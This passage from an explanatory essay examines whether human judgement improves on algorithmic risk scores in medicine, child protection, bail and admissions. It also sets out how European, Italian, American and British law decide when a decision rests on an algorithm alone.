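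Asking a second model to check the first may add little evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that systems which share a model family or a source of documents may provide much less independent information than the number of their messages suggests. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three humans rated how comprehensively other systems had analysed human rights cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41 and the humans 0.09. Each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the human average, but the humans agreed too little for their average to show that the models were wrong. The models may still have agreed because of a shared tendency, in which case their three matching ratings provide little more evidence than one.

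An agency that wants real corroboration can keep some evidence out of the model. The county could leave the call to the school out of the model and make it after the score is ready, without telling the teacher the result. The teacher's answer could then still contradict the score, and the county would lose no evidence provided that somebody combined the two correctly.

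## Whether human judgement improves on the algorithm alone

Researchers can measure how well people combine a score with other evidence if the outcome is eventually known. The most informative studies compare the algorithm alone, the person alone, and the person with the algorithm.

The oldest research, which began with Meehl's 1954 book, compares experts with simple formulas, and the formulas often did better. Alur and colleagues recall that by 1986 Meehl thought no other controversy in social science had produced so many different studies with such uniform results. This history explains much of the optimism about algorithms in public services, but it doesn't show what happens when experts see the formula's answer before deciding.

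Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the system, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the system was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about people working with current models.

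### Testing whether doctors add information

An expert who makes more mistakes than an algorithm may still know something that isn't in the algorithm's data. Alur and colleagues designed a test for this and tried it on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with internal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. A doctor decided whether to admit or discharge each patient. Guidelines recommend scoring a patient's risk from 0 to 23, based on nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, and advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

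The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient had a bad outcome, meaning an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the doctors' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Right decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
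|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone who scores above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Everyone who scores above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone who scores above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone who scores above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The rule with the highest threshold is right far more often than the doctors, but it misses over a quarter of the patients who need help. Per 1,000 patients, it would miss about 110 more than the doctors do and avoid about 350 needless admissions. The doctors' decisions are therefore better if a missed patient is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission. The rule with about the same sensitivity as the doctors (99%) has a slightly lower specificity than they do. Some doctors may have calculated the score themselves, so the comparison isn't strictly with human judgement alone.

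One can test whether the doctors add anything by comparing patients with the same score. Patients with identical values on all nine inputs would be more alike, but those groups are too small to analyse reliably, as the previous section described. Within most of the larger same-score groups, the doctors' decisions still predicted who would do badly. A better algorithm using the same nine inputs might have predicted it too, so the full test has three steps.

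1. Choose a family of algorithms that the hospital could realistically use. The researchers chose decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row about a patient.
2. Divide the patients into groups within which no algorithm in the family can predict the outcome. Formally, if *X* stands for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome, then |Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α within the group for every algorithm *f* in the family, where α is a small number.
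3. Check whether the doctors' decisions still go together with the outcome within each group.

Suppose one such group has 100 patients, 40 of whom will have a bad outcome. An algorithm can only give each patient a 40% risk. If the doctors admit 32 of those 40 and 30 of the other 60, 52% of the admitted patients and 21% of the discharged ones have a bad outcome. Knowing the doctors' decisions therefore improves the predictions, reducing the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0) from 0.240 to 0.218.

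Alur and colleagues prove that predictions using the doctors' decisions in this way have a lower error within the group than any algorithm in the family, by at least 4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2α, where *Ŷ* is the doctor's decision. In the example the covariance is 0.072, so the improvement is at least about 0.021 if α is close to zero.

The researchers formed seven groups using 2,893 of the patients and ran the test on the other 724. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within the groups, most usefully in the fourth. Over all patients, however, using the decisions reduced the error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could be due to chance. The test also doesn't show whether the doctors noticed something outside the nine facts, such as how ill the patient looked, or simply made better use of those facts than a short decision tree can.

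If doctors' judgement adds most in one group of patients, the hospital could ask for it there and follow a fixed rule for everyone else. One such policy automated 86% of decisions and lowered the false positive rate from the doctors' 77% to 54%, but its sensitivity was 97.4%, below the guidelines' minimum of 99%. A more cautious policy automatically admitted the 7.6% of patients at highest risk and left the rest to the doctors. Its error rates matched the doctors' because they had admitted every patient in that group anyway.

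### What hotline staff did with wrong scores

For a time after Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, its child-protection hotline staff saw some scores that were too low and others that were too high. A fault made some database queries return zeros, so parts of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Most scores were right or nearly right.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw with the scores the model would have given on the correct data. The study covers 11,802 referrals and leaves out those that the law required the county to investigate. At that time, staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a call with a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal. They investigated 66% of the calls flagged this way, but only 57% of those flagged because of the fault.

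Staff noticed underestimated risk more readily than overestimated risk. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as the agency later offered services to more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores in that range, compared with 15% of the others. Overestimated scores showed no such clear pattern except at the top of the scale.

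Staff took the score into account. Once the tool was in use, they investigated 71% of the families who belonged above the threshold, up from 58% before, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. Investigating families with worse histories more often would not by itself show that staff used the score, because staff who ignored it would have done the same, whatever the screen showed.

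The study is good evidence that people can protect families from a broken tool, but weaker evidence that they improve on a working one. The staff could look up the correct histories in a database, so they may have been catching mistakes that the software wouldn't have made with the right data. The study also used the model's intended score as its benchmark, and that score can be wrong about a child.

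The researchers suggest it helped that the staff had learned the job before the tool existed, which won't be true of later recruits. They also point out that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or staff might have relied on it instead of opening the original records.

### A judge with and without a recommendation

A randomised trial can show whether a tool that works as intended helps the person who uses it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people who have been arrested must deposit cash bail or can go free on a signature. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and a formula turns these predictions into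 a recommendation. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of them.

The results are hard to assess because when a judge demands bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released on signature. Randomising whether the judge sees the recommendation solves part of this problem. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, a judge who sees the recommendation releases 600 who stay out of trouble and 150 who offend. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 590 and 160 out of 1,000 similar people. Let *N* be the number in each thousand who would stay out of trouble if released. *N* is unknown but, apart from chance differences, the same for both groups. The judge demands bail needlessly *N* − 600 times with the recommendation and *N* − 590 times without it. Adding the releases that led to offences gives *N* − 450 and *N* − 430 mistakes,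 so the recommendation prevents 20 mistakes per thousand, whatever *N* is.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but the researchers could still set limits on how well it would have done. When the judge released someone and the tool would have demanded bail, the person's later conduct shows which of them was right. The uncertain cases are those in which the judge demanded bail and the tool would have released the person, and these made up only 89 of the 943 cases that the judge decided without help.

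The recommendation made little difference. The judge's decisions matched it in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75% when the judge had, and the rate of mistakes did not change. The tool alone did worse than the judge. It would have demanded bail in 36% of cases, while the judge did so in about 25% with or without its help, and much of the difference was people who would have caused no trouble. For violent crime, the tool's overall rate of mistakes was significantly higher than the judge's. A large language model deciding alone also did worse, but it was tested in 2024, so the result can't establish how 2026 models would do.

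The judge may have beaten the tool mainly by being more lenient. Only 5% of the cases led to a new violent crime, and counting both kinds of mistake equally favours leniency when the outcome is so rare. The same tool with a higher threshold might have come closer to the judge.

The researchers found no sign that seeing the tool's recommendation made the judge better at choosing when to override it, either in cases where the tool recommended bail or in cases where it recommended release. They present these interim results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the results as one judge's track record, so they may not apply to other judges. But they do fit the wider evidence. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision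 aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Two different scores for the same applicant

People who largely ignore a score gain little from it, but arbitrary variation in the score also affects them less. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective American university that was choosing its students for 2022. They trained two models on slightly different years of past applications. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of admission. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. The admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

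Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, those whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger disagreements did not have a consistently larger effect. According to Lee and colleagues, the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. The effect could still be substantial, because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a rise of one point would increase an applicant's probability of admission by a quarter.

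The officers may have given the score little weight or relied on it but disregarded small differences. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The university told them to treat the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and they also had essays and recommendation letters. If the university had admitted people on the score alone, some applicants would have won or lost a place because of which years of data the score's developers had used for training.

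The experiment also doesn't show whether the officers chose well. The models predicted what the university would have decided in the past, so even a perfectly accurate model would only have repeated the university's earlier judgements.

### Why people help in some settings and not in others

To improve on an algorithm, a person needs information that it lacks and must use that information correctly. A randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University suggests that this is possible. Lee and colleagues report that the trial's researchers estimated that advisers had plausibly relied on something outside the algorithm in about two-thirds of their interventions. The doctors also had such information from the patient, and the hotline staff had it from the call and the original records.

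People learn to use information correctly if they find out how their decisions turned out. Doctors in a Chinese pre-pregnancy check-up programme typically didn't know how earlier patients' pregnancies had ended when they assessed new patients. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that these doctors did not improve with practice during the study.

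Automation bias can stop people from using what they know. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when pilots rely on automatic warnings instead of checking for themselves. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary invasive test. Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, but people are less prone to it when they expect to answer for the decision.

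The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. This aversion weakens when users have some control over the output. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle check the truth now, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. If this pattern holds, the greater risk at Harry's eye clinic is that staff will accept a wrong result, while in a court it is that a judge will dismiss a useful one. But the studies also differ in profession and level of automation, so the kind of task may not fully explain the pattern.

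Even someone who avoids both tendencies can override the algorithm at the wrong times. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. A high override rate is therefore not evidence that a person is correcting mistakes.

Overrides can also widen or narrow the gap between groups, and Lee and colleagues report an example of each. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to replace a recommended default with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Allegheny County, the difference between the shares of Black and white children whose cases staff investigated was 9%, but it would have been 20% if staff had followed the algorithm alone. The Allegheny result shows that rules against overriding would not necessarily make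 a system more equal, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions about individual children were better.

### Replacing the weaker decision-makers

Because people differ so much, an agency could let the algorithm replace only those who do worse than it. Feng and colleagues developed a test for this using the Chinese check-ups, in which doctors examined couples who wanted a child and warned those at high risk of an abnormal birth. The researchers looked at 584 doctors with more than 300 patients each, about 584,000 couples in all. They trained an algorithm on one part of the data, compared it with each doctor on a second, and used a third to see how well the resulting mixture of doctors and algorithm would have done.

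Comparing the algorithm with the average doctor would be a mistake, because averaging can make doctors look worse than they are. Suppose an algorithm can reach a sensitivity of 20% with a false positive rate of 4%, 58% with 34%, or 80% with 64%, depending on its threshold. One doctor warns few couples and matches the algorithm at 20% and 4%, while another warns most couples and matches it at 80% and 64%. Their average is a sensitivity of 50% with a false positive rate of 34%, which is eight points below the algorithm's 58%, although neither doctor is worse than the algorithm. This matters for the Chinese doctors because some warned nearly everybody and others hardly anybody.

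The test therefore takes each doctor separately.

1. Estimate the doctor's sensitivity and false positive rate from past cases, and how uncertain these estimates are.
2. Look for a threshold at which the algorithm would have both a higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate.
3. Replace the doctor only if the probability that the algorithm is better in both respects is at least 95%.

Since the algorithm has to be better in both respects, nobody has to decide how much worse a missed risk is than a needless warning. Under this test, the algorithm replaced 269 of the 584 doctors, or 46%. The programme's overall sensitivity rose from 22.6% to 33.2%, and its false positive rate fell from 20.7% to 18.6%. If 500 of 10,000 couples would have an abnormal birth, the programme would warn 166 of them instead of 113, and it would give about 200 fewer needless warnings to the other 9,500.

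These gains are large partly because the doctors' warnings were uninformative. Taken together, their warnings were only 1.1 times as likely for couples who later had an abnormal birth as for other couples. The algorithm wasn't very good either. It gave a randomly chosen couple with an abnormal birth a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen couple without one about 69% of the time.

The results depend heavily on whether the doctor or the algorithm must be shown to be better. Feng and colleagues keep a doctor unless there is strong evidence that the algorithm is better. When they instead replaced every doctor who wasn't clearly better than the algorithm, only six or seven remained. They also could not find any mixture of doctors and algorithm that did better than the algorithm alone with a single threshold. A mixture did better only in a simulation in which more than a third of the doctors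 correctly used a fact that was unavailable to the algorithm.

A doctor with few patients is harder to replace under this test because there is less evidence about them, so the test can keep a poor junior doctor and replace a slightly better senior one. Replacing juniors as well would also have a drawback, because they may need to make imperfect decisions now to become good senior doctors later. The test replaced 51% of doctors who had worked only in township clinics, which mainly serve rural patients, and 40% of those who had worked only in county hospitals. Rural couples might therefore gain the most from the algorithm, but they would also be the most likely to lose a doctor's judgement.

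### What the recorded outcome leaves out

A doctor can look inaccurate because the data don't record everything the doctor considered. The Chinese data show whether a birth was abnormal but not how severe the abnormality was. A doctor who warns patients at a lower probability when the possible condition is grave would have more false positives than one who ignores severity, but might still give better advice. Feng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each doctor weighs false positives against false negatives in the same way for every patient. They acknowledge that this assumption would be doubtful in lending, where the size of a loan affects both the chance of default and how much the bank would lose.

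A warning may also change the outcome. If a couple followed a doctor's advice and then had a healthy child, a useful warning would look like a false alarm in the data. Alur and colleagues assume that a prediction doesn't affect the outcome, so they exclude decisions of this kind from their method. They argue that the assumption holds for the emergency patients because a doctor's decision to admit doesn't change how serious the bleeding is at that moment.

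In criminal justice, the considerations missing from the algorithm are often moral. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of risk scores for sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. The tool did not bring the gains in public safety its designers had expected. The leniency would be a mistake if preventing crime were the only aim, but many people think the young deserve less punishment for the same act, and Jorgensen would not let a court count age against a defendant at all.

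This objection can excuse too much. Feng and colleagues show that almost any record of poor predictions could be rational for someone with suitable views about which mistakes matter. A judge who is harsher towards Black defendants could also claim to have considered something that the data omit. The claim needs support from outside the record of predictions, such as checkable reasons that the decision-maker wrote down at the time.

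One such possible explanation is that doctors who gave more needless warnings had patients at higher risk, for whom extra caution made sense. The researchers found no strong evidence of this in the Chinese data. The doctors may still have considered the severity of each case, and the researchers suggest that future tests should follow patients for several years and include their long-term health.

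## When the law says a decision rests on the algorithm alone

A person who checks an output before acting on it may add a great deal to the decision or nothing at all. Lawmakers and judges use different tests to determine whether the decision rests on the algorithm alone. The test in European data protection law is mainly whether a person took part. Italian administrative courts consider whether an official could have rejected the output, and an American court has considered whether other reasons supported the result.

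### From the French data law to Article 22

The European rule began in France. A 1978 law on data processing barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and businesses could use such a profile to assess conduct, but not as the only basis for a decision.

In 1995 a European directive extended the ban on sole reliance to every member state. It gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated things such as their work, creditworthiness or reliability. Member states could allow exceptions, such as for contracts, if they protected the person's interests.

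The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to data on matters such as health or ethnic origin.

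Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only lets people object to them. Mike (2026) points out in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that a mere right to object would do least for the people least able to notice an automated decision and complain about it. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it.

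Read literally, Article 22 concerns who makes the decision, not what evidence it rests on. The article would apply if software refused a loan after reading an applicant's letters, payslips and references, but apparently not if a bank employee typed in the refusal after seeing only a score.

### A credit score as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an arrangement much like the bank employee's. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to make future payments. SCHUFA calculates a person's score by grouping them with people who have comparable characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group did. This method is close to Holm's description of purely statistical evidence.

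OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), OQ's score was 85.96%. If that was her probability of repaying, about one in seven borrowers with her score would default. Refusing them makes financial sense if a default costs the lender more than about six times what it earns on a repaid loan.

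After the data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22, which sets three conditions.

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Court treated this as sufficient.
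3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases, so the score did affect the applicant significantly.

The Court concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

Because the Court treated SCHUFA's automatic calculation of the score as the decision, the Court didn't need to ask how carefully the bank's staff had reviewed the score. The bank's actions mattered only as a measure of how much the score affected the applicant. Involving an employee who has only the score to go on therefore no longer keeps a case outside Article 22. Under European law, whether that article applies now depends on the evidence for a decision as well as on who makes it.

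The Court's other reason was that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, because it would not be making an automated decision. The bank might have to explain it but generally would not have the information to do so.

The judgment did not ban credit scoring. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, if the Wiesbaden judges determined that German law provided one. They had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The Court also did not find that a score is poor evidence. If an exception applies and the safeguards are in place, a lender may refuse someone on a score alone, though Holm's argument is a reason not to.

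Mike reads the judgment as also rejecting SCHUFA's claim to secrecy, but the Court did not decide whether a trade secret could justify withholding the factors. It addressed that issue in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to Mike, people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the logic even when a company invokes trade secrets, and a court or regulator must then balance the two interests.

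### How strongly a lender must rely on the score

The Court relied on the finding that banks refused low-scoring applicants in "almost all cases" and gave no percentage, so it is unclear how it would rule if a bank refused, say, two thirds of them.

A refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of reliance. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Staff at the first bank see only the score. Staff at the second also read payslips and bank statements, and would have refused 92 of the 100 without the score. The score decides nearly every case at the first bank but may have changed only three at the second. Similarly, the bail judge in Dane County often agreed with the tool's recommendation without having seen it. To find out whether a lender draws strongly on a score, a regulator would have to learn what else the staff knew and how they would have decided without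 the score.

A score can also be decisive only when it is low. Verfassungsblog describes lenders that automatically refuse anyone below a threshold but don't base every decision solely on the score. Such a lender may consider all the evidence about an applicant, but only if the applicant scores above the threshold.

The same thing would happen in the imaginary county with a base rate of 10%. When the software does not flag a call, the probability that the child is being mistreated is just over 1%, and a teacher's report of bruises would raise it only to about 8%. If the county treats both mistakes as equally bad, it has no reason to telephone the school. It therefore decides the 730 unflagged cases on the output alone, even though it consults teachers about the 270 flagged ones.

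Another difficulty, according to Verfassungsblog, is that the same score may be a decision when one lender buys it but not when another does. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it can't know how each buyer will use the score. Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and notes that American law already makes credit agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the buyer does. This proposal would be easier to apply, but it would extend the prohibition to scores that a lender hardly looked at.

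Mike collects decisions in which courts and regulators examined what the human did. Nearly all predate the SCHUFA judgment, so they show how authorities applied Article 22 before it, not how they have interpreted "draws strongly" since.

In 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority considered a university's plan to monitor examinations with software that analysed students' behaviour through their webcams and scored the likelihood of cheating. Professors would decide whether to investigate, but the authority was not satisfied, because they had no guidance on what the scores meant and might routinely confirm them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had closed four drivers' accounts after software detected suspected fraud. Uber said its staff in Kraków reviewed such cases, but it could not show what they had done, and the drivers had no real opportunity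 to give their side.

The Spanish authority came to the opposite conclusion about Caixabank in 2021. The bank profiled its customers, but its employees used their own judgement in deciding on credit and prices, so Article 22 did not apply. The authority still imposed fines totalling €6 million, because the bank had not properly informed customers about the profiles or obtained valid consent.

These cases depend on whether the reviewer could have reached a different conclusion. To do so, a reviewer needs other evidence as well as authority and time. A professor given guidance on what a cheating score means would learn how often such scores are right, but would still have to watch the recording or talk to the student to find out whether that student cheated. The Uber ruling comes closest to recognising this, since the evidence the reviewers lacked was the drivers' own accounts.

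The legal scholar Claudio Sarra, whom Mike cites, would require the organisation to prove that somebody intervened in the individual case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this is too strict. If a loan officer spends an hour on an applicant's accounts and ends up agreeing with the score, the outcome is unchanged, but the decision no longer rests on the score alone. It would make more sense to require that the officer's inquiry could have altered the outcome.

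Designing a system doesn't count as reviewing its decisions. Foodinho, a food delivery company, told the Italian data protection authority that its employees had set the parameters of its software by hand. The authority replied in 2021 that the software then applied those parameters to couriers without any human input. Article 22 can also apply to simple systems. In 2019 the Finnish ombudsman applied it to a lender, Svea Ekonomi, that automatically excluded applicants based on an age limit. The ombudsman objected that age by itself does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay.

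Article 22 does not cover some decisions that rest entirely on an output, because their effects are too small. In 2021 an Amsterdam court held that this was true of Uber's automated allocation of rides, but not of the fines that its competitor Ola automatically imposed on drivers. Mike generalises from such cases that the effect is temporary if software fails to offer somebody an opportunity, but that downgrading or penalising them changes their future opportunities too. This distinction suits taxi rides, because another passenger will soon come along, but it fits Hannah's case badly, because the one call that was screened out may be the only one anybody makes.

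### The Italian principle of non-exclusivity

Italian courts developed their own test in disputes about an algorithm that assigned teachers to state schools after a 2015 reform. The regional administrative court for Lazio rejected the practice outright, holding that no algorithm could provide the guarantees of a proper administrative procedure (Galetta and D'Ancona, *Italy*, 2026).

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was more receptive. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, it accepted full automation for standardised procedures that use objectively verifiable data and leave no room for discretion. In judgment 8472 that December, it set three conditions for using algorithms. The authority must make the algorithm's logic understandable, prevent discrimination, and not base the decision solely on the algorithm. Under the third condition, the principle of non-exclusivity,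 an official must be able to check the automated result and confirm or refute it.

The Council of State drew on the GDPR for these conditions, and non-exclusivity closely follows the wording of Article 22. But the Italian principle concerns how public authorities must act and, as Galetta and D'Ancona present it, lacks the GDPR's list of exceptions.

The information an official needs to refute a result depends on what the algorithm does. If software ranks teachers by points for seniority and family circumstances, it applies a rule to known facts, so an official can find a mistake by adding up the points again, without learning anything new about the teacher. If software predicts which taxpayers are evading tax, repeating the calculation would show only whether the software had worked as intended. To refute the prediction, the official needs other evidence, such as the taxpayer's accounts.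 The same principle therefore demands much more of an authority that uses predictions.

Galetta and D'Ancona suggest the principle can also mean that each authority must have someone who can explain the algorithm. They think an official who can explain it can reasonably confirm or deny its decision. This seems right for the teachers' points, but an official who knows exactly how a tax model works may still not know whether the person it flagged is honest.

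Later courts and legislators have kept the principle. In 2022 the regional court in Naples held that judges may have to assess what, until then, only a machine had assessed. The 2023 code on public contracts requires a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision". A 2025 law on artificial intelligence lets public authorities use AI only to support a person who remains solely responsible for the decision. It also leaves medical decisions to health professionals, and leaves the interpretation of the law and the assessment of facts and evidence to judges.

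Italian administration still uses full automation. For example, a computer may mark the answer sheets in competitions for public posts, because marking them involves no discretion and the candidates stay anonymous. This fits the distinction between rules and predictions, since a correct answer itself earns the mark.

### Loomis and the "other independent factors"

American courts have considered the same issue under the constitutional right to due process. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016, concerned a man accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him at high risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violence.

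The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under earlier supervision and his COMPAS risk scores. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that the judge should not have used COMPAS at all, because the company that made it kept its method secret, and because the tool took his sex into account and assessed him as a member of a group rather than as an individual.

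The Supreme Court of Wisconsin partly agreed with the last complaint. It accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual, and that a sentence determined by the score might violate due process. But it thought a judge who considers the score along with other information can still reach an individualised sentence, so it allowed judges to use COMPAS within limits. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

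The court upheld Loomis's sentence because "other independent factors" supported it. The trial judge had said at a later hearing that he would have given the same sentence without the COMPAS score, and the court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS.

Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* calls this reasoning a "troubling paradox". If a judge may use a score only when the sentence would be the same without it, there is no point in using it. If the score can change the sentence, the court has to deal with the due process problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so it has not resolved the paradox.

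The strength of the objection depends on what "determinative" means. In the county with the 10% base rate, neither a flag nor a teacher's report was enough for a visit, but the two together were. The county may use its flag if the law forbids only decisions for which the output is enough by itself. But if the law forbids every decision that the output changes, the flag is useless, as Brookings says.

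Parts of the Wisconsin opinion fit the milder rule. The court allows judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set the terms of supervision, and in those cases the score would clearly change the outcome. The first use is hard to reconcile with the ban on using scores to decide who goes to prison. But the court upheld the defendant's sentence because the score had not changed it, which is what the stricter rule would require.

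Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the decision in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, because to rely on something is to depend on it. The difficulty remains, since a judge who gives a score real weight must accept that it might decide the outcome.

The milder rule avoids the paradox but may not protect defendants much. Loomis's two offences carried a maximum of 17 years and six months, and the judge could have justified many different sentences within that limit. A judge could choose a longer sentence because of a score and still point to other factors that supported it.

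It is also hard to know what a judge would have done without the score. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *State v. Loomis* warns of anchoring, the tendency to base a judgement on whatever figure is at hand, however weak. A judge who sees a high risk score may increase the sentence without noticing, so a sincere assurance that the sentence would have been the same without it proves little. A randomised trial like the one in Dane County can measure the effect of scores over many cases, but it can't show whether the score changed Loomis's sentence.

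The Wisconsin court tried to make judges more sceptical of COMPAS by requiring written warnings in every sentencing report that contains a score. These include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores come from group data and that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities. The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that this is unlikely to work, because the warnings don't tell judges how strong the criticisms are or how far to discount a score. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, admitted that the court had not understood COMPAS well. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but received few answers.

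### Whether the factors were independent

The trial judge said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings, but the scores and the findings relied on some of the same facts. The report attached to the scores lists some of the information behind them. Loomis had 12 earlier arrests, had returned to custody at least five times while on parole, and had four new charges or arrests while on probation. The judge's own reasons included Loomis's criminal history and his record under supervision. That record was likely to produce a high score whatever else the questionnaire contained, so the score's agreement with the judge added little, and treating it as confirmation would count the same facts twice.

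The overlap was not complete. COMPAS also makes limited use of factors such as drug use and criminal associates, which may have added information to the record. The judge also considered the seriousness of the crime and, after hearing both sides, did not believe Loomis's account of the shooting. These considerations are separate from the arrest counts, but they mainly concern what Loomis had done and what punishment he deserved. They may also bear on his future conduct, but they don't confirm that the score was right.

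The court, then, used "independent" to mean that the other factors could justify the sentence without the score. Those factors still overlapped with the score's inputs, so their agreement with the score does not count in full as further evidence. The overlap does not by itself make the sentence unjustified, because a judge may consider a defendant's record without any software. But it does weaken the case for including the score, and it shows that several reasons for a sentence may rest on the same evidence.

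### The British test and the proposed change to Article 22

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also permits many more fully automated decisions, as long as the organisation provides safeguards, so whether a decision counts as fully automated matters less than it does in the EU.

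Before the Act, the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote guidance on AI that described meaningful involvement. Under that guidance, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should also weigh the recommendation, consider all the input data and take additional factors into account. That last requirement comes close to requiring other evidence, which the wording of the Act does not do.

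Two simple cases show how the tests differ. In the first, an employee sees only a score but is free to overrule it. In the second, a caseworker visits a family because an algorithm flagged it and a teacher reported bruises, and would not have visited because of the flag or the report alone. The table gives the most likely result under each test, even though courts devised the tests for different kinds of decision.

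| Test | Employee with only a score | Caseworker with a flag and a report |
|---|---|---|
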